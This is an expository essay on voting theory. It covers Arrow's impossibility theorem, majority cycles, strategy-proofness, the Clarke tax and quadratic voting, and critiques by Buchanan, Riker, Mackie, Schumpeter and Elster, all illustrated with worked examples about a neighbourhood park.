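Voters 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to a cold war, and voters 1 and 2 prefer a cold war to a hot one. A consistent person with those two preferences would prefer disarmament to a hot war, but voters 2 and 3 prefer the hot war. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the group votes on two options and then pits the winner against the third, the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

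Arrow asked whether any other rule could turn individual rankings into a group ranking without this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form.

1. The rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
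4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

He proved that with more than two options no rule can meet all five.

The fifth condition rules out some familiar methods. Arrow gives the example of a club whose three members award 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four candidates. Two members rank them x, y, z, w and the third ranks them z, w, x, y, so x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y drops out and the members award 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie on 7, even though no one has changed their mind about x or z and all three had placed y below x.

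Arrow first proves the theorem for two people, here called Ann and Bob. Suppose the rule sides with Ann when she prefers x to y and Bob prefers y to x. Suppose also that Ann ranks the options x, y, z and Bob ranks them y, z, x. The group puts x above y because the rule sides with Ann, and y above z because both prefer y to z. It must then put x above z, although Bob prefers z to x. By the fifth condition, only their rankings of x and z can affect this result, so the rule sides with Ann whenever she prefers x to z and Bob prefers z to x. Repeating this step for other pairs shows that Ann is a dictator.

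To avoid a dictator, the rule must therefore treat every dispute between Ann and Bob as a tie. Suppose Ann ranks the options x, y, z and Bob ranks them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, and their dispute over y and z is a tie, so the group must prefer x to z. But they also disagree about x and z, so that pair must also be a tie, and no group ranking can satisfy both requirements.

The rankings in the theorem can reflect a person's ideas of fairness as well as her own comfort, so selfishness is not the cause of the difficulty. Arrow traces it partly to a lack of information. His first and fifth conditions together exclude any comparison of how much different people gain or lose, because he thought such comparisons had no meaning. He kept Bentham's view that the social good depends on what individuals want, but gave up adding their gains and losses together. Someone who believes that people's gains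 can be compared, even roughly, can reject those conditions and still add them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Amartya Sen later extended Arrow's framework to include such comparisons, and that letting people grade options is another way to avoid the difficulty.

### Preferences that fit on one line

Arrow preferred to give up the demand that a rule work for every possible set of rankings. Black's single-peaked preferences show how this helps. The three options fall on a line from disarmament through cold war to hot war. Voters 1 and 2 have single-peaked preferences on this line, but voter 3 does not, because she ranks both ends above the middle. Her ranking is understandable, since she may think a country should either fight its enemy or stop paying to prepare. If she ranked cold war second instead, cold war would beat each of the other options by two votes to one,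 and the cycle would disappear.

In the original case, rearranging the options along the line cannot make the preferences single-peaked. Each of the three options is some voter's last choice, so whichever one goes in the middle, one voter will like it least, which single-peaked preferences rule out. Voters with single-peaked preferences can still disagree sharply about which position is best, as long as they see the options as lying on the same line. Some theorists hope that discussion brings voters closer to agreeing on such a line, and deliberation trials have tested the idea.

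The remedy is harder to apply when options differ in more than one respect. A town that must set both the size of a park and the share of the cost that businesses will pay cannot arrange its options along a single line. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that majority preferences over two or more such dimensions usually cycle, and that the cycles can extend over the whole range of policies. If voters vote honestly on each proposal, someone who controls the agenda can then lead them through a series of majority votes from almost any policy to almost any other.

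### Buchanan's objection to the search for a social preference

In "Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets" (1954), the economist James Buchanan argued that Arrow had asked the wrong question, because only individuals have preferences. A person with circular preferences may be confused, but there is no reason to expect a group's votes to form a consistent ranking. On this view, Arrow's theorem is valid but does not show a defect in democracy, because voting has no social preference to reveal.

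Buchanan even saw some good in cycles. A majority that holds together on every question can exploit the same minority year after year. When majorities cycle, today's losers can find allies and overturn the result, so no group has to accept permanent defeat.

Buchanan also criticized the assumption that people's values are given. He took from Knight the idea of democracy as "government by discussion", and argued that discussion makes sense only if people's values can change while they are deciding. If everyone had a complete and unalterable ranking of all the options, they might as well vote at once. This did not mean he expected discussion to end disagreement. Buchanan and Tullock later rejected the idea that conflicts of interest vanish once voters are fully informed, and treated unanimous agreement to a change as the only real measure of improvement.

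Arrow answered the first criticism in the second edition of his book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a group needs a consistent ranking so that its final choice does not depend on the path taken to reach it. Buchanan's defence of cycles works best for budgets and taxes, which come up for a vote every year, but less well for a war, where whoever set the order of the votes may win permanently. Arrow's reply does not address the point about discussion, because his theorem still assumes that everyone's ranking is already settled.

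### Riker and Mackie on the popular will

William Riker, an American political scientist, drew the most sceptical conclusion from these results in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). He used "populism" to mean the belief that elections reveal the will of the people and that governments should carry it out. He argued that no such will exists, because the outcome depends on the voting rule and on how skilfully people manipulate it.

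The winner can depend on the voting rule even when there is no cycle. Suppose 40 voters rank three candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. If each voter names one candidate, A wins with 40 votes. If the top two go to a run-off, C beats A by 60 to 40. In head-to-head votes, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. Each candidate therefore wins under a rule that many people would call fair, even though the preferences are single-peaked and everyone votes honestly.

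Riker also argued that politicians exploit such gaps. In 1956 the House of Representatives considered federal money for building schools. A majority adopted an amendment to withhold the money from segregated schools, and the amended bill then failed. Many Republicans voted for the amendment and against the bill. Riker believed they had used the amendment to drive away southern Democrats, who would otherwise have supported the bill. He concluded that nobody can be sure any result is free of such tricks, since an observer sees votes and not preferences. He still thought elections were worth having because they let voters remove officials.

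In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's historical cases and argued that the evidence for them was weak. For example, Riker had estimated how voters in the American presidential election of 1860 would have ranked the four candidates, and found a cycle. Mackie made different estimates and found none. The school vote is ambiguous too. A member who wanted no federal money at all, but preferred the amended bill to the original, would have voted for the amendment and then against the bill even when voting honestly.

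Mackie also objected to the calculations that make cycles look common. These usually assume that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. With three voters and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings (about 5.6 percent) produce a cycle. The figure rises to about 8.8 percent in a very large electorate, and further with more options. Real voters share parties, newspapers and circumstances, so their rankings cluster, and in a large electorate even modest clustering tends to make cycles much rarer.

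Riker's argument also has two logical weaknesses. To show that a politician manipulated a vote, a historian has to know what the voters or legislators really wanted, which Riker said could not be known. And if results are too arbitrary to show that voters approve of a policy, it is hard to see how they could show that voters disapprove of an official.

Mackie's case is persuasive about cycles but less decisive about the choice of rule, since the 100 voters above would elect three different people under different rules without any cycle. One can reply that the rules disagree because some of them ignore information. A one-name ballot doesn't record that 60 of the 100 voters put A last, or that a majority prefers B to each rival. That is a good argument for collecting fuller rankings. But even if a majority winner nearly always exists, this does not show that voters held those rankings before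 the campaign began.

### Intensity and the utilitarian total

A majority vote can be free of cycles and manipulation and still choose the option that does less good, as in the vote on the park. Buchanan and Tullock make this point in their chapter *Simple Majority Voting*. They observe that many people vote out of duty and care little about the question, and that the slightest preference on either side may decide it. If those who felt strongly could compensate those who did not, both groups might be much better off.

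The legal scholar John Hart Ely, quoted in Manski (2024), *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, was more hopeful. He wrote in 1977 that people who care less are less likely to vote or to persuade others, so intensity still affects the result. This may be right where turnout is low and voting is easy for everyone. But a sense of civic duty weakens the effect, and a poor tenant who cannot leave work on polling day may care more than many who vote.

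Voters' mistakes can also carry information about intensity. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) models voters who act on slightly inaccurate impressions of their own utility. Someone who barely prefers an option will often vote the wrong way, and someone who strongly prefers it seldom will. Faint preferences then partly cancel out, and the size of a majority says something about how much people care. The paper repeats a lower bound on distortion, which is the worst-case ratio between the welfare of the best option and that of the option a rule picks:

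distortion ≥ (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

Here β is higher when votes follow utilities more closely. The bound applies to any rule that is less likely than a random draw to choose an option that loses every head-to-head contest. It is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10. The unavoidable loss is therefore greater when voters make fewer mistakes, because an accurate ranking doesn't show how strongly voters prefer one option to another.

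The most systematic reply to the intensity objection is Pivato's *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (2014), which assumes that people's utilities can be compared. For any two options, each voter's utility difference is their utility from the first minus their utility from the second. The majority prefers the first option if the median of these differences is positive, and a utilitarian prefers it if the mean is positive. Majority rule and utilitarianism therefore agree whenever the median and the mean have the same sign. If this holds for every pair of options, one option beats each of the others by majority vote and also produces the most total welfare.

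The two signs must match if the mean is further from zero than one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences spread. In the park vote the mean is only about 1.7 dollars and the standard deviation is about 27, so the signs were far from guaranteed to match. When one option is much better than another on average and people do not differ too widely, a majority will prefer it.

Pivato then considers large electorates in which each voter's utilities are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. If the median and mean differences in utility have the same sign for every pair of options, the chance that majority rule picks the utilitarian best option approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows. In one example with seven options and constants chosen for illustration, the chance is at least 97.5 percent with 10,000 voters. The normal distribution meets the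 condition, apart from exact ties. So do some models in which voters' ideal points are spread evenly around a centre and voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal. In *Statistical utilitarianism* (2013), he reaches similar results for other voting rules when information about utilities is very noisy.

A large electorate removes sampling error, but it does not correct a lopsided distribution of preferences. If the five residents become a million voters, each equally likely to want 10, 20, 30, 40 or 150 dollars, about 60 percent will still vote for 30 over 50, and 50 will still be better in total under the original assumption about how values fall. More voters don't help a persistent minority either. If nine-tenths of the voters each gain 1 unit from a law and the other tenth each lose 20, the law passes however many people vote, even though the average person loses 1.1 units.

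Pivato cites an older result that makes the condition easier to judge. In 1969 Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor separately showed that simple majority rule gives the highest expected total utility among rules that treat all voters alike, if each voter's utility from an option is either 0 or 1 and is drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, all voters who prefer one option to the other do so equally strongly. Yaron Azrieli and Semin Kim later studied the case where some voters expect to have more at stake than others. They found that, among rules that give voters no reason to lie, the best is a majority vote that gives those voters more weight.

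Pivato calls the agreement between median and mean a mild assumption. Manski doubts that anyone should rely on it without evidence, and asks what a vote reveals if we assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. He places everyone's utility between 0 and 1, makes voting compulsory and has everyone vote honestly. Suppose that everyone's utility is 0.7 under the present policy, and 60 percent vote for a new one. Those who voted for the change must expect a utility between 0.7 and 1, and the others between 0 and 0.7. Average utility under the new policy could therefore be anywhere between 0.42 and 0.88. This range includes 0.7, so the vote does not show which policy is better, and Manski proves that this is true in general.

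A planner could still try to limit the damage from a wrong choice. Keeping the present policy could forgo a gain of at most 0.18 in average utility, while adopting the new one could lower average utility by up to 0.28, so a planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would reject the proposal despite its 60 percent support. Manski shows that such a planner adopts a proposal only if its share of the vote exceeds average utility under the present policy. If people were badly off, with average utility at 0.4, 45 percent of the vote would be enough. He knows of no existing voting procedure that makes change harder to adopt when people are already doing well.

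## Rules designed to make voters reveal how much they care

A council that wants to weigh how strongly voters feel can ask them, but voters then have a reason to exaggerate. Starting in the 1970s, economists designed voting rules to remove that reason.

### Why voters misreport

Samuelson, the economist who proposed defining preference by choice, explained in 1954 why governments find it hard to learn what public goods are worth. A public good is something like street lighting, which everyone can enjoy at once whether or not they helped to pay for it. A shopper has to buy tea to get any, but a resident who pretends not to want lighting still benefits from the lamps his neighbours paid for. If the council charges residents according to what they say the lamps are worth to them, each has a selfish reason "to give false signals", in Samuelson's words, by understating that value, and the street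 gets too little lighting. If it charges everyone the same whatever they say, people who want more lighting gain by exaggerating.

Voters can gain by misreporting their preferences even when the ballot doesn't record how strongly they hold them. Suppose seven neighbours choose between a park, a car park and allotments by naming one option each, with ties going to the park. Three name the park and three name the car park. The seventh likes allotments best and the park least. If she honestly names allotments, the park wins the tie. If she names the car park instead, it wins by four votes to three, and she prefers it to the park.

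A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved a theorem about rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick a single winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking, and at least three options can win under some combination of ballots, the only strategy-proof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite among those options always wins.

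Like Arrow's theorem, this one holds only under certain conditions. Majority voting is strategy-proof when there are only two options, and choosing the median voter's favourite is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. The resident who wanted the most street lighting gains nothing by asking for even more, and the one who wanted 20 dollars' worth could move the median of 30 only by asking for more than 30, which would take it further from what he wants. Drawing one ballot at random and following it is also strategy-proof, but Gibbard thought this left too much to chance.

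The theorem does not show that lying is common, either. The seventh neighbour had to know how the other six would vote, and few people in a large election know anything comparable. But none of these ways around the theorem measures how strongly voters care, so economists turned to money to measure it.

### The Clarke tax

In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed taxing anyone whose answer changes the decision. The council still adds up the residents' stated values, but the tax equals the net loss that the change causes everyone else, calculated from the others' answers. The table shows what happens if all three residents answer honestly and the park goes ahead.

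| Resident | Value | Total of the other two | Decision without this resident | Tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | +40 | −35 | No park | 35 |
| Night worker | −15 | +20 | Park | 0 |
| Van owner | −20 | +25 | Park | 0 |

Only the parent changes the result. She pays 35 dollars, the combined loss to the other two, and keeps a gain of 5. If the night worker instead writes −25, the total falls to −5 and the park is not built. Without him, the other two would have built it and gained 20 dollars between them, so he pays 20 to avoid a loss of 15 and ends up 5 dollars worse off than if he had told the truth.

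People have no reason to lie under these rules because their answers don't affect the price they pay. The other two answers total −35, so the park costs the parent 35 dollars whether she writes 36 or 36,000. Her answer determines only whether she gets the park at that price. If she answers honestly, she gets it when it is worth more than 35 dollars to her and avoids the charge when it is worth less. William Vickrey had used the same idea in 1961 for an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and in 1973 Theodore Groves described a general family of such payments. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to these rules because it requires allowing for every possible preference, while they assume that the park is worth the same number of dollars to a person however much tax that person pays.

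The tax can't be given back to the three residents, which is a serious drawback. If the council shared the parent's 35 dollars between the other two, the van owner could write −24 instead of −20. The total would still be positive, at +1, but the parent's tax would rise to 39 dollars and his share from 17.50 to 19.50. If the money goes elsewhere, the parent gains 5 dollars while her neighbours lose 35, so the three of them are 30 dollars worse off than they would be with no park. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont later proved that no strategy-proof rule can always choose the option with the highest total value and also always balance its budget. Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock, who promoted the tax in 1976, reasonably expected the waste to be small in large electorates such as cities, where few people change the result, but it can be large in a group of three.

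Collusion is a greater danger. If the night worker and the van owner each agree to write −1,000, the park fails. It would still fail if either one withdrew, so neither has changed the result and neither pays anything. In *Quadratic voting and the public good*, the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl point out that any two people can get whatever they want this way, as can one person who registers twice. The tax also gives more weight to people who can afford to write large numbers, and it can suddenly leave someone with a very large bill. Posner and Weyl conclude that in forty years the tax had essentially no effect on how anyone makes collective decisions.

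Experiments suggest that people do not always respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. The Swedish economist Peter Bohm reported an early test in 1972. A broadcasting company paid 211 people in Stockholm to come to its studios and asked how much they would give to see a new half-hour comedy programme, which it would show if the answers covered the cost. One group expected to pay whatever they stated, which gave them a reason to understate, and their answers averaged 7.61 kronor. Another group expected to pay nothing, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, but their average was only 8.78, and the difference was not statistically significant. People who answered a hypothetical question averaged 10.19. Bohm's results suggest that Samuelson's problem may be less severe in practice than in theory, but the groups were small, little money was at stake, and the instructions gave people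 reasons to answer truthfully.

In laboratory tests of the Clarke tax, people misreported their values even though they had nothing to gain by it. Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac (2000) told each participant what a project was worth to them, and found that fewer than one bid in ten matched that value. Toshiji Kawagoe and Takehiko Mori (2001) thought participants might not see why honesty was in their interest. When they only explained the rule, fewer than a fifth of answers were honest, but when they also handed out a detailed table of payoffs, nearly half were. People learn little from experience with the tax because many false answers cost them nothing, just as the parent would get the same park at the same price if she wrote 50.

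### Quadratic voting

Weyl proposed a rule with simpler prices, called quadratic voting. People buy votes for or against a proposal, and n votes cost n² dollars, so one vote costs 1 dollar, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The side with more votes wins, and the organisers return the money to everyone in roughly equal shares. Groves and John Ledyard had suggested quadratic prices in the 1970s for deciding how much of a public good to provide, and Weyl adapted the idea to a choice between two options.

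Suppose getting her way is worth u dollars to a voter, and she thinks each extra vote raises the chance of it by p. Then n votes are worth p × u × n to her and cost n². At that point another small fraction of a vote costs her at a rate of 2n and benefits her at a rate of p × u, so she stops buying when the two are equal:

n = p × u / 2

If p is the same for everyone, each person buys votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose the three residents all believe p is 0.1. The parent buys 2 votes for 4 dollars, the night worker buys 0.75 of a vote and the van owner buys 1. The park wins by a quarter of a vote, which is the right outcome because its total value is positive.

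Other pricing rules can produce the wrong result. If n votes cost n³ dollars, the parent buys about 1.15 votes and her neighbours buy about 1.52 between them, so the park fails. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that quadratic pricing is the only rule that always selects the option with the higher total value when voters share the same p. If the price of extra votes rises much faster than this, everyone buys about one vote, as in an ordinary election. If the price per vote is nearly constant, the person who cares most decides the outcome.

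Voters will not all share exactly the same p, so Weyl and the mathematician Steven Lalley also studied what happens when each voter works out the best number of votes to buy. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl 2014) assumes a choice between two options. Each voter's value is drawn independently from the same bounded distribution, and voters know the distribution but only their own value. They care only about the result and their money, and a very close vote produces something between a win and a loss. Under these assumptions, the expected loss of welfare approaches zero as the electorate grows, even though p is never exactly equal across voters. When the two sides are balanced on average, Lalley and Weyl conjecture that the loss is inversely proportional to the size of the electorate, so doubling the number of voters would halve it.

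When one side is clearly ahead on average, the result depends on whether the electorate contains an opponent whose value for the outcome is among the most extreme possible, whom Lalley and Weyl call an extremist. If the leading side bought a great many votes, no one could change the result, and its supporters would be wasting their money. If it bought very few, many opponents could each afford to overturn the result alone. The leading side therefore buys just enough votes that only an extremist would find this worthwhile. The chance that an electorate contains an extremist is roughly inversely proportional to its size, but that small chance gives everyone else a reason to keep voting.

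By the paper's formula, someone with a stake of 100 dollars would spend only a few cents in a balanced electorate of a million people whose stakes are typically about that size. Posner and Weyl report an objection from Louis Kaplow and Scott Kominers that, at that price, a sense of duty or the wish to voice an attitude could easily matter more than the calculation. If most people simply buy one vote each, quadratic voting turns into majority voting. The outcome could also be worse than under majority voting, because people buy votes in proportion to p × u, not u alone. If a campaign convinces the night worker and the van owner that p is 0.12, they buy 2.1 votes between them and defeat the park, although nobody's values have changed. Weyl's calculations suggest that such motives do little harm when they are unrelated to what people want, but campaigns try to stir up only one side.

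Collusion is harder under quadratic voting than under the Clarke tax, though still worthwhile. One person who spends 100 dollars gets 10 votes, but a hundred people who spend a dollar each get 100 votes in total. An effective conspiracy therefore needs many members, who may be easier to catch and may be tempted to keep their money.

### Paying with money or with credits

Quadratic voting with real money adds up what people are willing to pay, so it gives the rich more weight, as the dollar values of the park did. Ben Laurence and Itai Sher showed in 2017 why this matters for utilitarians. Suppose 60 tenants would each pay 10 dollars for a new clinic and 40 landlords would each pay 20 to prevent it. The landlords' total is 800 dollars and the tenants' is 600, so quadratic voting rejects the clinic, though a majority vote would approve it. If a dollar matters twice as much to a tenant as to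 a landlord, the clinic would do more good than harm. Laurence and Sher accept that quadratic voting does better than majority rule when wealth is unrelated to what people want, but it may do worse when rich and poor are on opposite sides.

Laurence and Sher also question the rule's legitimacy. They argue that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence the outcome of major public questions, and that selling votes for money denies this to the poor even when it produces the better result. Posner and Weyl reply that a government could charge wealthier people more per vote or combine the reform with redistribution, and that majority rule denies people the freedom to express how strongly they feel. *Voting Squared*, their 2015 proposal for using the rule in politics, also argues that open payment might replace less visible ways of buying influence, such as lobbying. Laurence and Sher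 think it is worse to write an advantage for the rich into the voting rule than to fail to prevent one elsewhere. Charging by income would answer much of their objection, but the government would have to decide how much a dollar matters to each person, which the price system was supposed to make unnecessary.

The political theorist Josiah Ober rejects the assumption that votes should measure how strongly people feel. According to Posner and Weyl's summary of Ober (2017), in *Equality, legitimacy, interests, and preferences*, he argues that citizens have an equal interest in some matters, such as national defence, and that equal votes express equal respect. He also fears that putting a price on votes would encourage people to buy them outside the system. Posner and Weyl reply that citizens disagree even about defence, such as when a country should use force, and that quadratic voting lets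 people who know more about a subject give it more weight. The second reply holds only if the people who feel most certain are also the best informed, and Posner and Weyl admit that nobody has formally analysed the case.

All of these critics object much less to the rule if everyone receives the same budget of artificial credits to spend across several issues. Equal budgets remove the advantage of the rich, but credits still let people trade influence, so equal budgets don't answer an older objection that *Impartiality and democracy* mentions, that there is something inherently wrong with selling a vote.

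Credits also change what the votes measure. Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 credits each and vote on a park and a library. The park is worth 8 to Ann and the library 6, while the same projects are worth 80 and 60 to Bob. If they think their votes are equally likely to matter on both issues, each buys 8 votes for the park and 6 for the library, since 8² + 6² = 100. The votes show that both care more about the park, but not that Bob cares ten times as much as Ann about each project. A community may decide to count them equally anyway, and there are good reasons to, but that is a decision about fairness. The resulting total is no longer the sum of happiness that Bentham wanted to maximize.

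The efficiency theorem does not automatically apply to credits. In their 2018 paper, Lalley and Weyl address this by assuming that voters can save credits for many later decisions, and that society considers the distribution of credits fair enough to measure welfare in credits. Posner and Weyl concede that nobody had proved a similar result for a fixed set of issues. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) studies that case.

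### Tests in surveys and budgets

Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) ran the largest early test, a survey reported in *Quadratic voting in the wild*. They recruited 4,850 registered American voters and asked about ten policies, including a ban on abortion and a higher minimum wage. They randomly assigned some people to an ordinary seven-point scale, some to quadratic voting with 100 credits, and the rest to both in turn. About two-thirds of each group finished. People using credits took about 132 seconds to vote, compared with 102 for those using the ordinary scale.

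Answers on the ordinary scale clustered at the extremes, whereas quadratic votes were more often moderate. The budget partly forces this, because nobody with 100 credits can cast more than about three votes on each of ten issues. A better sign that the votes carried information came from a final question, which asked people which issues they wanted to learn how to influence. According to Posner and Weyl, the number of votes predicted these requests even among people whom the ordinary scale had grouped together as holding extreme views. But asking for information is not much of a sacrifice, no decision depended on the survey, and Posner and Weyl had co-founded the company that ran it.

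Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, gave people slightly more reason to care about the result. They recruited 647 Californians to vote on four proposals that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot, and promised 250 dollars to an organisation supporting each proposal that passed. Half the participants used a simplified quadratic rule, casting either four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2. The other half used storable votes, with one ordinary vote on each proposal and a bonus vote to add to any of them. Each participant also divided 100 points among the proposals to show how important each one was.

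Quadratic voting and storable votes both produced the same four results as majority voting. The closest vote was on a proposal to make state police report undocumented immigrants, which failed under the quadratic rule by 124.6 to 124.4. Since this was only one election under each rule, Casella and Sanchez resampled their participants to simulate 10,000 elections for each. Both rules did better than majority voting on average. Quadratic voting let minorities win more often and achieved higher average welfare than storable votes, but minorities also won more often when they should have lost. The welfare figures are based on the 100 points, which assume that everyone cares equally in total, so they could not show whether a minority cared more about politics as a whole.

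Politicians have used quadratic voting too. In 2019 Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives had far more spending bills than money to pay for them. Each of the 41 members received 100 credits to spread over 107 bills, and a bill on equal pay for women came first with 60 votes. This showed that legislators could use the system, but nobody knew how much they valued each bill, so nobody could check whether the ranking was right.

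A reader commenting on Marginal Revolution's *Quadratic Voting in the Field* (2019) asked what would stop people from trading single votes with many others. Suppose ten legislators have 100 credits each, and each cares about a different bill. If they each spend all their credits on their own bill, each bill gets 10 votes. If they instead agree to spend 10 credits each on all ten bills, each bill gets about 32. A secret ballot makes such promises hard to enforce, but legislators who work together every day may keep them anyway.

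RadicalxChange, a non-profit that promotes quadratic voting, tried it on a small community budget in Harlem. In *Quadratic Voting in New York City*, the group describes the system as secure and practical, but that does not show that the money went where it would do the most good.

Work from 2025 has concentrated on funding and collusion. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) models two voters who agree to split their voting power evenly between their two favourite projects. An even split produces more votes in total because the votes a voter casts for a project equal the square root of the weight she puts on it. If she puts 90 percent of her weight on one project and 10 percent on another, she casts about 1.26 votes, compared with 1.41 if she splits it evenly. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) reports results from a crowdfunding platform that uses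 quadratic funding, a related method of allocating money. Under the standard formula, a project's funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred gifts of 1 dollar produce 10,000 dollars of funding, while a single gift of 100 dollars produces 100. The paper suggests that its changes to this formula could also improve quadratic voting, but the platform's results come from donors, not voters.

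### What an honest answer leaves open

A strategy-proof rule does not affect how people come to hold the preferences they report. Even if a council ran the Clarke tax perfectly, with no collusion, confusion or wasted money, it would learn only what people preferred on the day they voted. If they voted after the trial summer, when the night worker had come to like the park, the parent would pay 10 dollars for it instead of 35. If they voted after years of rejection had worn down the parent's wish for a park, the park proposal would fail and nobody would owe tax.

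Counting intensity may give campaigners more reason to change what people want. In an ordinary election, a party gains nothing by making its existing voters angrier, but under quadratic voting an angrier voter may buy twice as many votes.

Filling in the ballot may also affect preferences. In the survey by Quarfoot and colleagues, people with credits changed their answers about five times on average, compared with about once for people using the ordinary scale. Those with credits may have been working out which issues they had always cared about most, or the budget may have led them to form new priorities.

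## The philosophical objection: politics makes the preferences it counts

All of these voting rules take people's preferences as given. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that politics creates them. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he called the popular will "the product and not the motive power of the political process", a line that Elster quotes. If politicians produce the preferences that an election counts, even a perfect count mainly shows how persuasive those politicians are.

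### Schumpeter's manufactured will

Schumpeter attacked what he called the classical doctrine of democracy, which he traced to the eighteenth century and the utilitarians. It holds that there is a common good, that argument can bring any reasonable person to see it, and that the people elect representatives to carry it out. In the chapter *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, he argued that people mean different things by the common good. Some Americans wanted their country to arm itself and fight for what was right all over the world, while others wanted it to attend to its own problems. No argument could settle this, because they disagreed about what a society is for. Even people who share a goal may disagree about how to reach it, as people who all want health disagree about vaccination.

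Schumpeter then argues that a voter has a will worth counting only if he knows what he wants, checks the facts and draws sensible conclusions from them, independently of pressure groups and propaganda. A want that someone else has planted in the electorate cannot be one of the "ultimate data" of democracy. Schumpeter doubts that many voters come close to this standard. In passages that Beliefnet quotes, he compares political persuasion to advertising, where repeated assertion counts for more than argument, and calls the voter's will largely "not a genuine but a manufactured will". Bentham had also accused rulers of deluding the public, but he expected a free press and education to cure this.

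The fact that politics produces the popular will does not show that anything is wrong with it. A voter might turn against a tariff because a candidate has explained its effects or because of a catchy slogan, and in both cases politics has produced the preference. Elster sets Schumpeter's theory aside partly because its stress on manipulation blurs the difference between adding up given preferences and changing them through rational discussion.

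Schumpeter also believed that a dictator could sometimes give people what they wanted when an election could not. His example is the religious settlement that Napoleon imposed on France in 1801 and 1802. Catholics and their opponents would never have agreed to it, and the peasants, who wanted their priests back, were afraid the bishops would threaten their hold on the land they had gained in the revolution. Yet all of them accepted the settlement once Napoleon imposed it. Schumpeter infers, partly from the French class structure and partly from how popular the settlement made Napoleon, that they had wanted something like it all along. But popularity after the event is weak evidence of what people wanted before it, because people often come to like an arrangement they can't change.

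### Elster's case against counting preferences as they are

Elster's argument does not depend on propaganda. His first objection is that a voting rule may choose something everyone dislikes if people misreport what they want. Suppose three residents each rank four uses for a plot of land, and the council gives each resident's choices 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, from first to last. One resident most wants a park, another allotments and the third a car park, and all three put a rubbish depot last.

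| Resident | Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Park, allotments, car park, depot | Park, depot, allotments, car park |
| 2 | Allotments, car park, park, depot | Allotments, depot, car park, park |
| 3 | Car park, park, allotments, depot | Car park, depot, park, allotments |

If everyone is honest, the three favourites tie on 9 points. Any one resident can break the tie by moving the depot to second place, which takes points from the rivals. If all three do this, the depot wins with 9 points to 7 for each of the others. No one could tell from the reported rankings that this is a mistake, because no option ranks above the depot on every list.

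Elster considers a second difficulty more basic, and it remains even when everyone is honest. The fox who calls the grapes sour does not want them, so under a rule that counts preferences, he loses nothing if he is kept from them. But it would be odd to justify excluding him by citing a preference that the exclusion itself caused. A prohibition can also create a desire. If the van owner wants to park on the plot only because the council forbids it, he will lose interest as soon as the council allows it, so giving him what he wants cannot satisfy him.

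An economist might reply that shopkeepers sell people what they want without asking where the want came from. Elster accepts this for purchases, as far as the options differ only in how they affect the buyer. A vote also affects other people, who may object if it rests on spite or on a dislike the voter has copied from his neighbours. Elster calls it a confusion to apply the standards of the market in the forum, the place where citizens decide matters together. Many purchases affect other people too, and Elster grants that a voting rule could deal with nuisances of this kind, such as people dumping rubbish in one another's gardens. But he denies that adding up the wants people bring to politics could produce a just distribution of a society's resources.

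### Two decisions that both win approval

The park example shows the extent of the difficulty. The table compares the residents' original values in dollars with their values after the parent has given up on a park and after the night worker has come to enjoy one.

| | Parent | Night worker | Van owner | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the decision | +40 | −15 | −20 | +5 |
| After a refusal | +10 | −15 | −20 | −25 |
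| After building | +40 | +10 | −20 | +30 |

Measured by the residents' new values, the council's decision is the better one in either case, by 25 dollars if it refused the park and by 30 dollars if it built it. A majority vote held the following year would also confirm either decision.

Comparing the totals of 30 and 25 can't settle whether the council should build the park, because each total compares park with no park using a single set of values, and neither measures how satisfied the street is overall. Suppose we score life without a park as zero whatever people's values are. Building then scores 30 and refusing scores 0, so the council should build. If we score life with a park as zero instead, refusing scores 25 and building scores 0, so it should refuse. The residents' preferences don't determine which zero to use.

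The council could rely on the values people held before it decided, which add up to +5, but earlier circumstances shaped those values too. The parent may have grown up beside a park, and the van owner may be attached to the plot only because earlier councils left it empty. Counting the values people hold on one day gives an advantage to whoever influenced them before then.

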